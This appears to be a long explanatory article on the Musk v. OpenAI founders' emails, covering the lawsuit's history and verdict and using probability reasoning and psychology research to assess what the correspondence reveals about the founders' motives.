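# The Musk v. OpenAI Emails as Evidence of AI Founders' Motives

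## What are the Musk v. OpenAI emails, and how did they become public?

The Musk v. OpenAI emails are the private correspondence of the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They date mostly from 2015 to 2018 and became public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in 2024. Both sides published messages that helped their case. Over two years the collection grew to include text messages, internal Microsoft email, sworn testimony and Brockman's private journal. OpenAI's declared mission is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, should benefit all of humanity. Readers have used the documents to judge how much that mission motivated the founders, and how much they were motivated by rivalry with Google, control of the company or money.

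*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases, is the easiest place to read many of the emails. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, narrated the events of the same years in her ruling of 15 January 2026, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She noted that the parties might disagree about the significance or framing of the facts in the exhibits, but not about their existence.

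### The people

In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC). On 25 May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman planned to start with seven to ten researchers, using a spare building in Mountain View, and to have a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. By November the proposed board consisted of Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, Altman and Musk became its co-chairs. Altman also brought Musk the terms of an early deal with Microsoft,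 which in September 2016 offered $60 million of compute (the hardware and processing time used to train AI systems) for $10 million.

Musk, who already headed Tesla and SpaceX, supplied money, publicity and help with recruiting. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By the judge's count, he actually gave about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space. He resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying for the offices until September 2020, so he gave a little under $10 million of the total after leaving.

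Brockman, later OpenAI's president, did much of the daily work of building the organisation. He drafted the launch announcement, sent offer letters, collected figures on what Google and Facebook paid their researchers, and asked Musk to approve his answers to a fact-checker at *Wired*. Many of the early emails are his reports and questions to Musk, with Altman copied.

Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google, was the scientific authority among the four. His decision to join mattered enough that Musk asked Altman on launch day whether he had "come back with a solid yes". In the emails, Sutskever explains the research to the others and sometimes corrects them. When Musk suggested in February 2016 that the field was slow to work out "concepts", Sutskever replied with a list of other unsolved problems. In January 2016, Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become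 less open about its science as AI came closer.

Shivon Zilis, whom the judge identified as an OpenAI board member and Musk employee, carried messages between Musk and the other founders when relations were bad. She also had children with Musk, which did not become public until 2022. Demis Hassabis co-founded and leads DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The founders regarded DeepMind as their main competitor in hiring researchers and building AGI. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole staff.

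### The lawsuit

Musk alleged that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It was a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and passed any excess to the nonprofit. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it that July, $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

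Musk first sued in California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that the new suit added claims under RICO, the federal racketeering law. Musk expanded the complaint in November. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that Musk, who had by then founded his own AI company, xAI, was trying to slow a competitor. That same month, Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases. The first would cover the claims about OpenAI's founding and funding, and the second would cover antitrust claims, some other claims, and OpenAI's countersuit.

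OpenAI and Microsoft then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A court may grant it only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter, and it must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request entirely and Microsoft's in part. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive Musk about keeping the nonprofit. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). But the ruling established only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk, and the judge had not weighed his reading of the notes against OpenAI's.

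No jury considered the emails as evidence of fraud, because the judge allowed Musk to drop his fraud claims on 24 April 2026, the last Friday before jury selection. To prove fraud in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knew a statement was false and intended the plaintiff to rely on it, so jurors would have had to judge the founders' state of mind. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the original 26 claims remained: breach of charitable trust (using a charitable gift against its purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs elsewhere). A claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped in the breach also went to trial. Musk sought up to $134 billion in damages and asked the court to direct the money to OpenAI's charitable arm.

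*OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reports that the parties had also agreed to an advisory jury, whose findings the judge is free to reject. The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April and lasted three weeks. Musk testified over three days, and Zilis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers answered that existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial, though the founders had written a good deal about it.

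Both sides focused on honesty in their closing arguments. Musk's lawyer, Molo, told the jurors that if they could not trust Altman, the defendants "cannot win", as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk was a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted the finding the same day. Her decision, which Fortune (2026) quoted from CNBC, was that the two claims "are dismissed as untimely".

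That result rests on the statute of limitations, which gives a plaintiff a fixed number of years to sue. In a case like this one, the period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off for each count: 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the first two dates correspond to three-year and two-year limits. The third is exactly three years before he filed the expanded complaint that added Microsoft to the case.

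OpenAI had good evidence on this point. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His side replied that the change was gradual, that OpenAI's disclosures were thin, and that he could not have known the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. In January the judge thought the question was open enough for a trial. After the verdict she said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

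So the verdict concerns what Musk knew, or should have known, and when. Jurors could have voted for it whether or not they believed that Altman and Brockman had deceived him. On the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, they answered only the questions about timing and did not reach the allegations themselves. Their findings do not establish Musk's claim that the only open question was "WHEN they did it", or the OpenAI side's claim that his suit was "an after-the-fact contrivance". No court has ruled on what the founders wanted.

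Musk immediately said he would appeal. He argued that the result would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Federal appeals ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment, and parts of the case were still open in the summer. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and every other claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that an order could bring the antitrust claims forward, but noted that the judge had sounded sceptical of them.

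As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal he announced, and there is no sign that a higher court has changed the verdict. A Chinese news report of 26 November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), still describes the California case as one that Musk lost. The report covers a separate suit in Texas, due before a jury in March 2027, in which two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. That suit has little to do with the founders' correspondence.

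### The releases

The documents became public in five main batches, and someone with an interest in the case chose what to include in each.

| Date | Who published | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI, on its website, days after the state suit | A handful of emails, among them Musk's call for a $1 billion commitment, the "Yup" exchange about openness, and a 2018 proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla |
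| November 2024 | Musk, as exhibits to his enlarged federal complaint | A much longer run of founders' emails from May 2015 on: Altman's first proposal, hiring and pay, the Microsoft terms, the quarrel of September 2017 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, on its website | Further correspondence, chiefly about the 2017 talks on a for-profit company |
| January 2026 | The court, in unsealed papers from the summary judgment motions | Extracts from Brockman's journal, deposition transcripts, internal Microsoft email and meeting notes |
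| April and May 2026 | Both sides, as trial exhibits | Hundreds of pieces of evidence, alongside live testimony |

OpenAI posted the first and third batches without a court order, as much for public relations as for the litigation. The journal came out through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. Its author had not written it for anyone else to read. The technology site The Verge kept a list of the trial exhibits, which is a useful index to the last and largest batch.

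The public record is still incomplete. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint request to keep some material sealed, but said she would reconsider if the same documents came up at trial. Some of the published emails are also redacted. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a black bar covers the name of the person who wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 to warn that giving AI away might make the world less safe. That warning prompted Sutskever's reply about becoming less open. Bars also cover whole lines of a February 2016 message from Musk about DeepMind's chances.

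Only extracts of the journal are public. After parts of it came out in the Musk case, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York asked for the journal too. Law360 reported that in February 2026 OpenAI urged the New York judge to refuse, calling the demand a "severe invasion of privacy".

### Emails, texts, notes and testimony

Most of the collection is email, which is also the most useful part for most purposes. An email records the exact words, the sender, the recipients and the minute of sending, and the reply often appears directly below. Some of the emails also contain drafts of public statements. On 8 December 2015, three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman exchanged versions of the opening paragraphs of its announcement, so a reader can compare what each of them wanted the public to read.

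Text messages make up a smaller share, and not all of them date from the founding years. In one from February 2023, which Musk's lawyers disclosed in November 2025, Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk in public. The message is evidence of the two men's relationship five years after Musk left the board, and only very indirectly of why they started OpenAI.

Documents in which one person records what others said require more care. After Musk wrote on 20 September 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment from the others, Altman replied directly that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis relayed further assurances. The words attributed to Altman in that exhibit, "[g]reat with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it", look like her shorthand for a conversation. They are good evidence of the message she relayed, but weaker evidence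 of how Altman phrased it or what reservations he expressed.

Musk's lawyers call Brockman's papers a "diary", OpenAI has called them a "personal journal", and the judge called them "personal files" and "electronic notes". Some entries record meetings. In November 2017, for example, Brockman wrote down what he and Sutskever had just told Musk about raising money for the nonprofit, and the judge relied on his account of that meeting. Other entries are private reflections on Musk, the company's structure and Brockman's own prospects, and they don't record anyone else's words.

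The Microsoft papers show that meeting notes can sometimes be too incomplete to support much of a conclusion. Someone at a meeting of executives in October 2020 wrote down a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", and the phrase stops there. When Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in the ruling on FindLaw, she had to fill in the missing object herself, writing that it was "presumably" OpenAI.

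Depositions are sworn testimony taken before trial. Witnesses answer in complete sentences, but they are speaking years after the event and have a stake in the lawsuit's outcome. Musk testified in his deposition that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". OpenAI's lawyers promptly cited the remark as proof that he had known early enough to sue in time.

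## What would count as evidence of a founder's motive?

A motive is the desire or concern that moves someone to act. It differs from an intention, which is what the person means to do, and from a justification, which is the reason the person gives to others. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a motive as giving "birth" to an intention, in a passage quoted in *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976). Different motives can lead to the same intention. In 2015 Altman intended to start a nonprofit AI laboratory. Fear of what AI might do, a wish to beat Google, or ambition could each have led him to that plan, and he could have given the same justification in each case.

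Even a verdict on the fraud claims that Musk dropped would not have settled the founders' motives, because a jury could have found that Altman and Brockman meant to deceive him without deciding why.

### Reasons suited to an audience

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that people explain their conduct with a stock of reasons their listeners will accept, and that this stock varies with the setting. A reason that satisfies investors may sound selfish to volunteers, so the same person gives each group a different one. On this view, a stated reason is good evidence of what the audience approved of and much weaker evidence of what motivated the speaker.

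The founders discussed their audiences openly. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the launch announcement should above all appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wanted to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and said this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk asked for two versions, one to make the general public root for them and a longer one for recruits. On 8 December he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A month later, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

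These messages prove that the founders chose the language of the mission partly for its effect, but not that the language was insincere, since people who believe in a cause also choose their words to win support for it. Brockman put the ideal and its usefulness in neighbouring sentences and apparently saw no conflict between them.

Many sociologists followed Mills and stopped asking what lies behind the words. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes a tradition that studies "motive talk" as justification or excuse and treats conduct almost as if it were unmotivated. It also notes a strong dissent by Campbell in 1996. Readers of the founders' emails want to know what moved the founders, which that tradition leaves out. *Talking Your Self into It* (2019) argues that an account someone first gives as a justification can later become a real motivation. A founder who began using the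 mission to recruit could therefore have come to care about it more, especially once he was surrounded by people who had joined because of it.

### Several motives at once

Concern for the mission, rivalry with Google, a desire for control and a desire for money can all move one person at the same time. The least flattering of these need not be the "real" motive, as Sanchez (2007) explains in *Real Motivations*. Suppose someone acts out of spite but could not bring himself to do so without a respectable reason as well. Neither motive would have been enough alone, so neither has a better claim to be the real one.

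A more useful approach is to ask which motives affected a particular decision. For example, would the founder have chosen differently if he had not cared about money but everything else had been the same? The answer can change from one decision to the next. Money might have had no influence on someone's choice to join OpenAI but a strong influence on his view of its structure two years later.

Altman expected money to affect whether researchers joined, but he didn't want it to affect what they did once they were there. His first detailed plan, in June 2015, offered them "significant financial upside" that would be "uncorrelated to what they build", in the form of shares in Y Combinator's start-ups. On launch day, with DeepMind about to make its counteroffers, he evidently believed in the staff's idealism but was not prepared to rely on it alone. He told Musk that they were "all motivated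 by the mission here" and in the same message proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

### How much one email can show

The likelihood ratio is a way of measuring how strongly a document supports a claim about motive. It is the probability that the document would exist if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would exist if the claim were false. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before seeing the document) by this ratio gives the new odds:

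new odds = prior odds × P(document if the claim is true) ÷ P(document if the claim is false)

On the afternoon of 11 December 2015, Musk emailed eight members of the new team, copying Altman. He congratulated them and wrote that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". Most of the message is about hiring, which he called "our most important consideration".

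The email may be weaker evidence than it sounds that the mission moved Musk, because he might have written something like it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of his doing so was 0.95 if the mission moved him and 0.85 if it did not. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. A reader who began at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, would end at 1.12 to 1, or about 53%.

The result depends mostly on the second number, and there are good reasons to set it high. Any leader of a poorly paid nonprofit team would want to encourage it on the day a richer rival was trying to hire it away. Altman had also used the phrase about four hours earlier, when he told Musk that the recruits were joking that DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". A reader who thinks an unmoved Musk would have written the email only half the time would put the second number at 0.50 and reach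 about 66%.

An admission against the writer's own interest can be evidence of a motive even if most people with that motive never make one. Suppose a founder tells a colleague in writing that he was motivated by money. The probability that he would write this might be only 0.30 if it were true, but 0.05 if it were false, since people who aren't motivated by money have even less reason to write it. The ratio is 6, which raises a prior of 50% that money motivated him to about 86%. Brockman and Sutskever made roughly this kind of admission about financial return in 2017.

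An admission may still serve its writer, since people sometimes confess to a fault to regain someone's trust. If that possibility raises the second probability to 0.15, the ratio falls to 2 and the result to 67%. The absence of an admission is weak evidence. On the original figures, it would lower the probability from 50% to about 42%, and by less in a collection that litigants selected.

Ten emails like the one of 11 December would not be independent evidence, because a founder who finds a way of speaking that works on recruits will keep using it whatever his motive. Independence would mean that, whether or not the mission moved Musk, knowing about one email would not help to predict the next. In that case, the reader could multiply 1.12 by itself ten times, which gives a ratio of about 3, and reach 75%. But after the first email, each of the other nine might have a probability of 0.99 if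 the mission moved him and 0.98 if it did not. All ten together would then bring the reader to only about 55%.

Many similar messages mostly show that the founders had a consistent way of talking. One message to a different audience, or one that put the mission first when that was inconvenient, would add more evidence of their motives than several more speeches to the team.

### Ranking the evidence

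By the same reasoning, the more easily someone without the motive could have produced a piece of evidence, the less it shows about the motive. The table ranks the kinds of evidence in the record on this basis, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Musk's reply to a *New York Times* query in April 2016, which gave the wish to keep AI out of one company's or person's control as the reason for creating OpenAI | Reputation, publicity |
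| Recruiting message | The email of 11 December 2015 | The need to hire and keep staff |
| Private message to an ally | Altman's note to Musk about the staff's motives and pay | A wish to keep the ally's money or goodwill |
| Private note | Brockman's journal | A passing mood, or self-flattery |
| Costly choice | Taking a large pay cut, or giving away money | Some other benefit that made the cost worthwhile |

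What a founder admits in a document can matter more than the document's place in the table. For example, a sentence in a public statement that makes the founder look bad may reveal more about motive than a flattering one in a diary.

The last kind of evidence is a choice that requires a sacrifice, since anyone can claim a motive without giving anything up. Brockman considered using pay as such a test. In February 2016 he was trying to hire Andrew Tulloch, who by his account was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. OpenAI's standard offer was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to join only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut". Musk replied, "Let's go higher." A better offer makes a candidate more likely to accept, but his acceptance is then weaker evidence that he cares about the mission.

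The size of a sacrifice is also easy to misjudge. Recruits could take the bonus as Y Combinator stock, and Brockman estimated that $125,000 of stock could be worth about $750,000 when they could first sell it, eight years later. Someone who accepted a low salary might have been making a reasonable investment.

Musk's promise to make up the rest of the $1 billion cost him nothing to write. The roughly $38 million he actually gave is better evidence that he cared about OpenAI, even if he could easily afford it. But it does not show why he cared, because concern for humanity, rivalry with Google and a desire to run the laboratory would all have been reasons to give. The most informative decisions are those in which a founder could satisfy one motive only by sacrificing another.

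### Do people know their own motives?

Founders might hide or embellish their motives, but they might also be mistaken about them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause and report that, which feels to them like introspection.

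In their best-known experiment, the two psychologists asked 52 passers-by in a shop to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. In a version with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people also favoured the garment on the right.

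In another experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider does. Participants read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment.

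For ratings of intelligence, participants' estimates closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), and the outsiders' correlation was 0.98. Participants' estimates for the other three qualities were very inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The outsiders made much the same mistakes. Both groups seemed to be using common beliefs about what affects such judgments, and those beliefs happened to be right about intelligence.

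If the founders were like these participants, Musk's account of why he backed OpenAI would be little more accurate than a well-informed stranger's guess. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that delay was perhaps the most important cause of error, because people forget what influenced them and give a conventional explanation instead. Their participants usually answered within minutes. The founders testified much later, so their testimony deserves less trust than their emails, even when a witness is trying to be honest.

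The experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. The studies also could not show that people are never right about their reasons. Critics also objected that the theory never properly defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found that participants did have some access to their own reasons.

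A more recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may know that she compared the knit and sheerness of the stockings without knowing that their position influenced her choice. Similarly, Altman could accurately remember worrying about Google's power and still be wrong about whether that worry caused his decision, and the cause is what a reader of the emails wants to know.

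The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine features, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

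The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People were worse at identifying the shortcuts they had used to reach a decision, but they were more accurate overall than decision scientists had predicted. They were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests they had some knowledge of their own minds that the observers lacked.

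Morris and colleagues attribute part of the earlier pessimism to its methods. Older studies of this type of choice assumed that everyone weighs every feature, but only 40% of these participants did. The two sets of results can also be reconciled, because people expect to consider a home's features when choosing one, whereas nobody thinks of the position of stockings on a table as a reason to choose them. Founders are therefore likely to be better at ranking the considerations they consciously weighed than at noticing an influence they would not have thought of as a reason. However, the participants had nothing to lose by admitting which features of a home they cared about.

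Having something at stake can also bias how people judge evidence, as Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein found in mock lawsuits. Each pair of participants read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the motorcyclist was suing for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each guessed what a real judge had awarded and could earn a reward for accuracy. In the earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Because participants had a reason to guess accurately, the gap was probably not just posturing. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating the information selectively.

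In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students formed 49 pairs, and the researchers asked half the participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 rather than $21,783. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves.

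Another version varied when participants learned their roles. Autor (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found fewer settlements when people knew their role before reading the case. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

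These experiments were about fairness and predictions, so they bear on motives only by analogy. But they make it more plausible that Musk and Altman could each tell a self-serving story about the same emails without lying. They also suggest giving more weight to what a founder wrote before he had a side to defend, and so more to the messages of 2015 than to those of September 2017, when the founders were already bargaining with one another.

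The psychologist Daniel Batson studied a situation closer to that of the founders, in which people want to look good as well as get what they want. In experiments that he and his colleagues published in 1997 and 1999, participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. When free to choose, 70 to 80% took the better task, although fewer than 10% said afterwards that this was the most moral thing to do.

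Batson then gave participants a coin and suggested that flipping it would be a fair way to decide. About half flipped it, in private. By chance, about half of those people should have gotten the better task, but 85 to 90% did. Some had evidently ignored or reinterpreted the result, yet people who flipped the coin rated their own conduct as more moral than people who didn't flip it rated theirs. The coin-flippers divided the tasks evenly only when participants faced a mirror after a reminder about fairness.

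Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. The samples were small and the stakes trivial, so the percentages cannot be applied to company founders. But nobody was watching the participants flip the coin, and many still seem to have wanted to think well of themselves. A founder writing in a private journal may have the same wish, even though he has no colleagues or recruits to impress there.

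## Was OpenAI founded to stop Google from controlling AGI?

In the first message of the founding correspondence, on 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He then proposed a nonprofit, pay for recruits and a promise to support regulation as ways to achieve this. He did not explain what was wrong with Google, and Musk did not ask, which suggests that they already agreed.

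Someone could write that sentence because they feared Google would misuse AGI or because they wanted to build it first. In 2015 either motive would have led to the same actions, mainly hiring the best researchers quickly, so most of the emails fit both. The emails are more useful where the founders discussed who would control AGI if they built it, or wrote to people they were not trying to recruit.

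### From the proposal to the launch

In his plan of 24 June 2015, Altman proposed that the laboratory build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the "distributed version of the future" and thought it was the safest. Many people would use the technology, but a foundation would own it. Five governors, four of them technology billionaires, would decide how to use it when it was not obvious what was good for the world. Altman was therefore proposing to prevent control by one company by giving control to five people. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

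Musk did care who would be in charge. In October Altman proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

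In November Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind" because the name conveyed the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same exchange he offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". The exchange is good early evidence that Musk's fear went beyond business, because he had no need to persuade Altman, who already agreed with him.

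But the exchange contains both the fear that a single owner will use AI to rule everyone else and the fear that AI will destroy humanity whoever owns it. Giving everyone the technology might reduce the first danger while increasing the second.

The founders did not mention Google in the drafts of their launch statement. They were hiring from Google, so they had good reason to be tactful. In his version of 8 December, Musk promised to spread AI widely so that its power would not be "overly concentrated", and Altman shortened this to a belief that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". This principle matches what Musk had written privately about DeepMind a few weeks earlier, so he did not invent it for the press.

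### Hassabis objects to openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket and warn him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He linked to the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* Early releases of the email hid Hassabis's name, but it appears in an unredacted trial exhibit that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces.

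Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders six minutes later. Sutskever explained that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as AGI came closer, although everyone should still benefit from the result. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, less than an hour after Hassabis's message.

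Sutskever said that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the short term, and Hassabis complained that Musk, Altman and others were praising open source in interview after interview. The public was hearing a simpler commitment to openness than the one the founders held.

But they had these reservations before the launch. In his June plan, Altman mentioned "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and in November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything dangerous. They also did not try to keep their reservations secret. In March 2016 Brockman wrote, in a draft answer to *Wired*'s fact-checker that Musk approved, that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

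The January exchange therefore shows that the founders overstated their commitment to openness, and that at least one of them valued openness as a way to recruit. It does not show that they were insincere about sharing AI's benefits, a goal Sutskever reaffirmed in the same email. Musk's one-word reply also makes it hard to know how much of that email he was endorsing.

The exchange raises a more serious problem for the plan to keep power from concentrating. In his answers to *Wired*, Brockman argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That works only if other people have comparable systems. If OpenAI stopped sharing its science just before AGI arrived, it would be in the position the founders feared Google would be in, and everyone else would have to trust its promise to share the benefits. Neither Sutskever nor Musk mentioned this problem.

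The founders did not fault Google for keeping its AI closed, either. In May 2016, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently worried that OpenAI would make closed AI look wrong. He told Musk he would reassure them that OpenAI had no objection to proprietary work and might earn revenue one day.

### "One mind to rule the world"

On February 19, 2016, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was rising every year and would likely pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

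Three days later, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If it won, he wrote, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was answering Brockman's questions about pay, and along with this fear for the world he showed a dislike of losing, warning that without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

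Musk's fear is still more credible in his reply to Brockman than in his launch-day message to the staff. He could have answered Brockman with only "Let's go higher." He had no obvious need to mention his own distress or to concede that DeepMind deserved its progress because of its talent.

Musk gave a similar reason publicly on 27 April. When *The New York Times* asked him about Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical", he answered that AI's power should be "widely distributed" and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." This would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the private messages of November and February.

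### Where the phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from

The founders used the phrase "AGI dictatorship" for a future in which one person or company controls AGI and, through it, everyone else. Some press reports attribute the phrase to Musk. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes the February 2016 message about mental stress, then describes Musk as "further" airing the concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Sciencing's *The Chilling Concern Elon Musk Had About Google's Deepmind AI* also combines the message with the dictatorship concern.

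Sutskever and Brockman used the phrase "AGI dictatorship" in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, nineteen months after Musk's message. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives the full text. They described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we."

The email is good evidence that Musk had expressed this worry, because he would have noticed if Sutskever and Brockman had invented it. It is weaker evidence that he used the word "dictatorship". His own phrases were the ring and the "one mind", and they may have chosen a stronger one. They were trying to persuade Musk not to insist on absolute control of a new company, and their next sentence warned that he could become a dictator himself. "So do we" is also not entirely reliable as a statement of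 their own fears, because agreeing with Musk about Hassabis made it easier to criticize Musk.

The misattribution removes this context by presenting Musk as the author of a warning about dictatorship, when he was one of the two people it was about.

### What grounds did they have?

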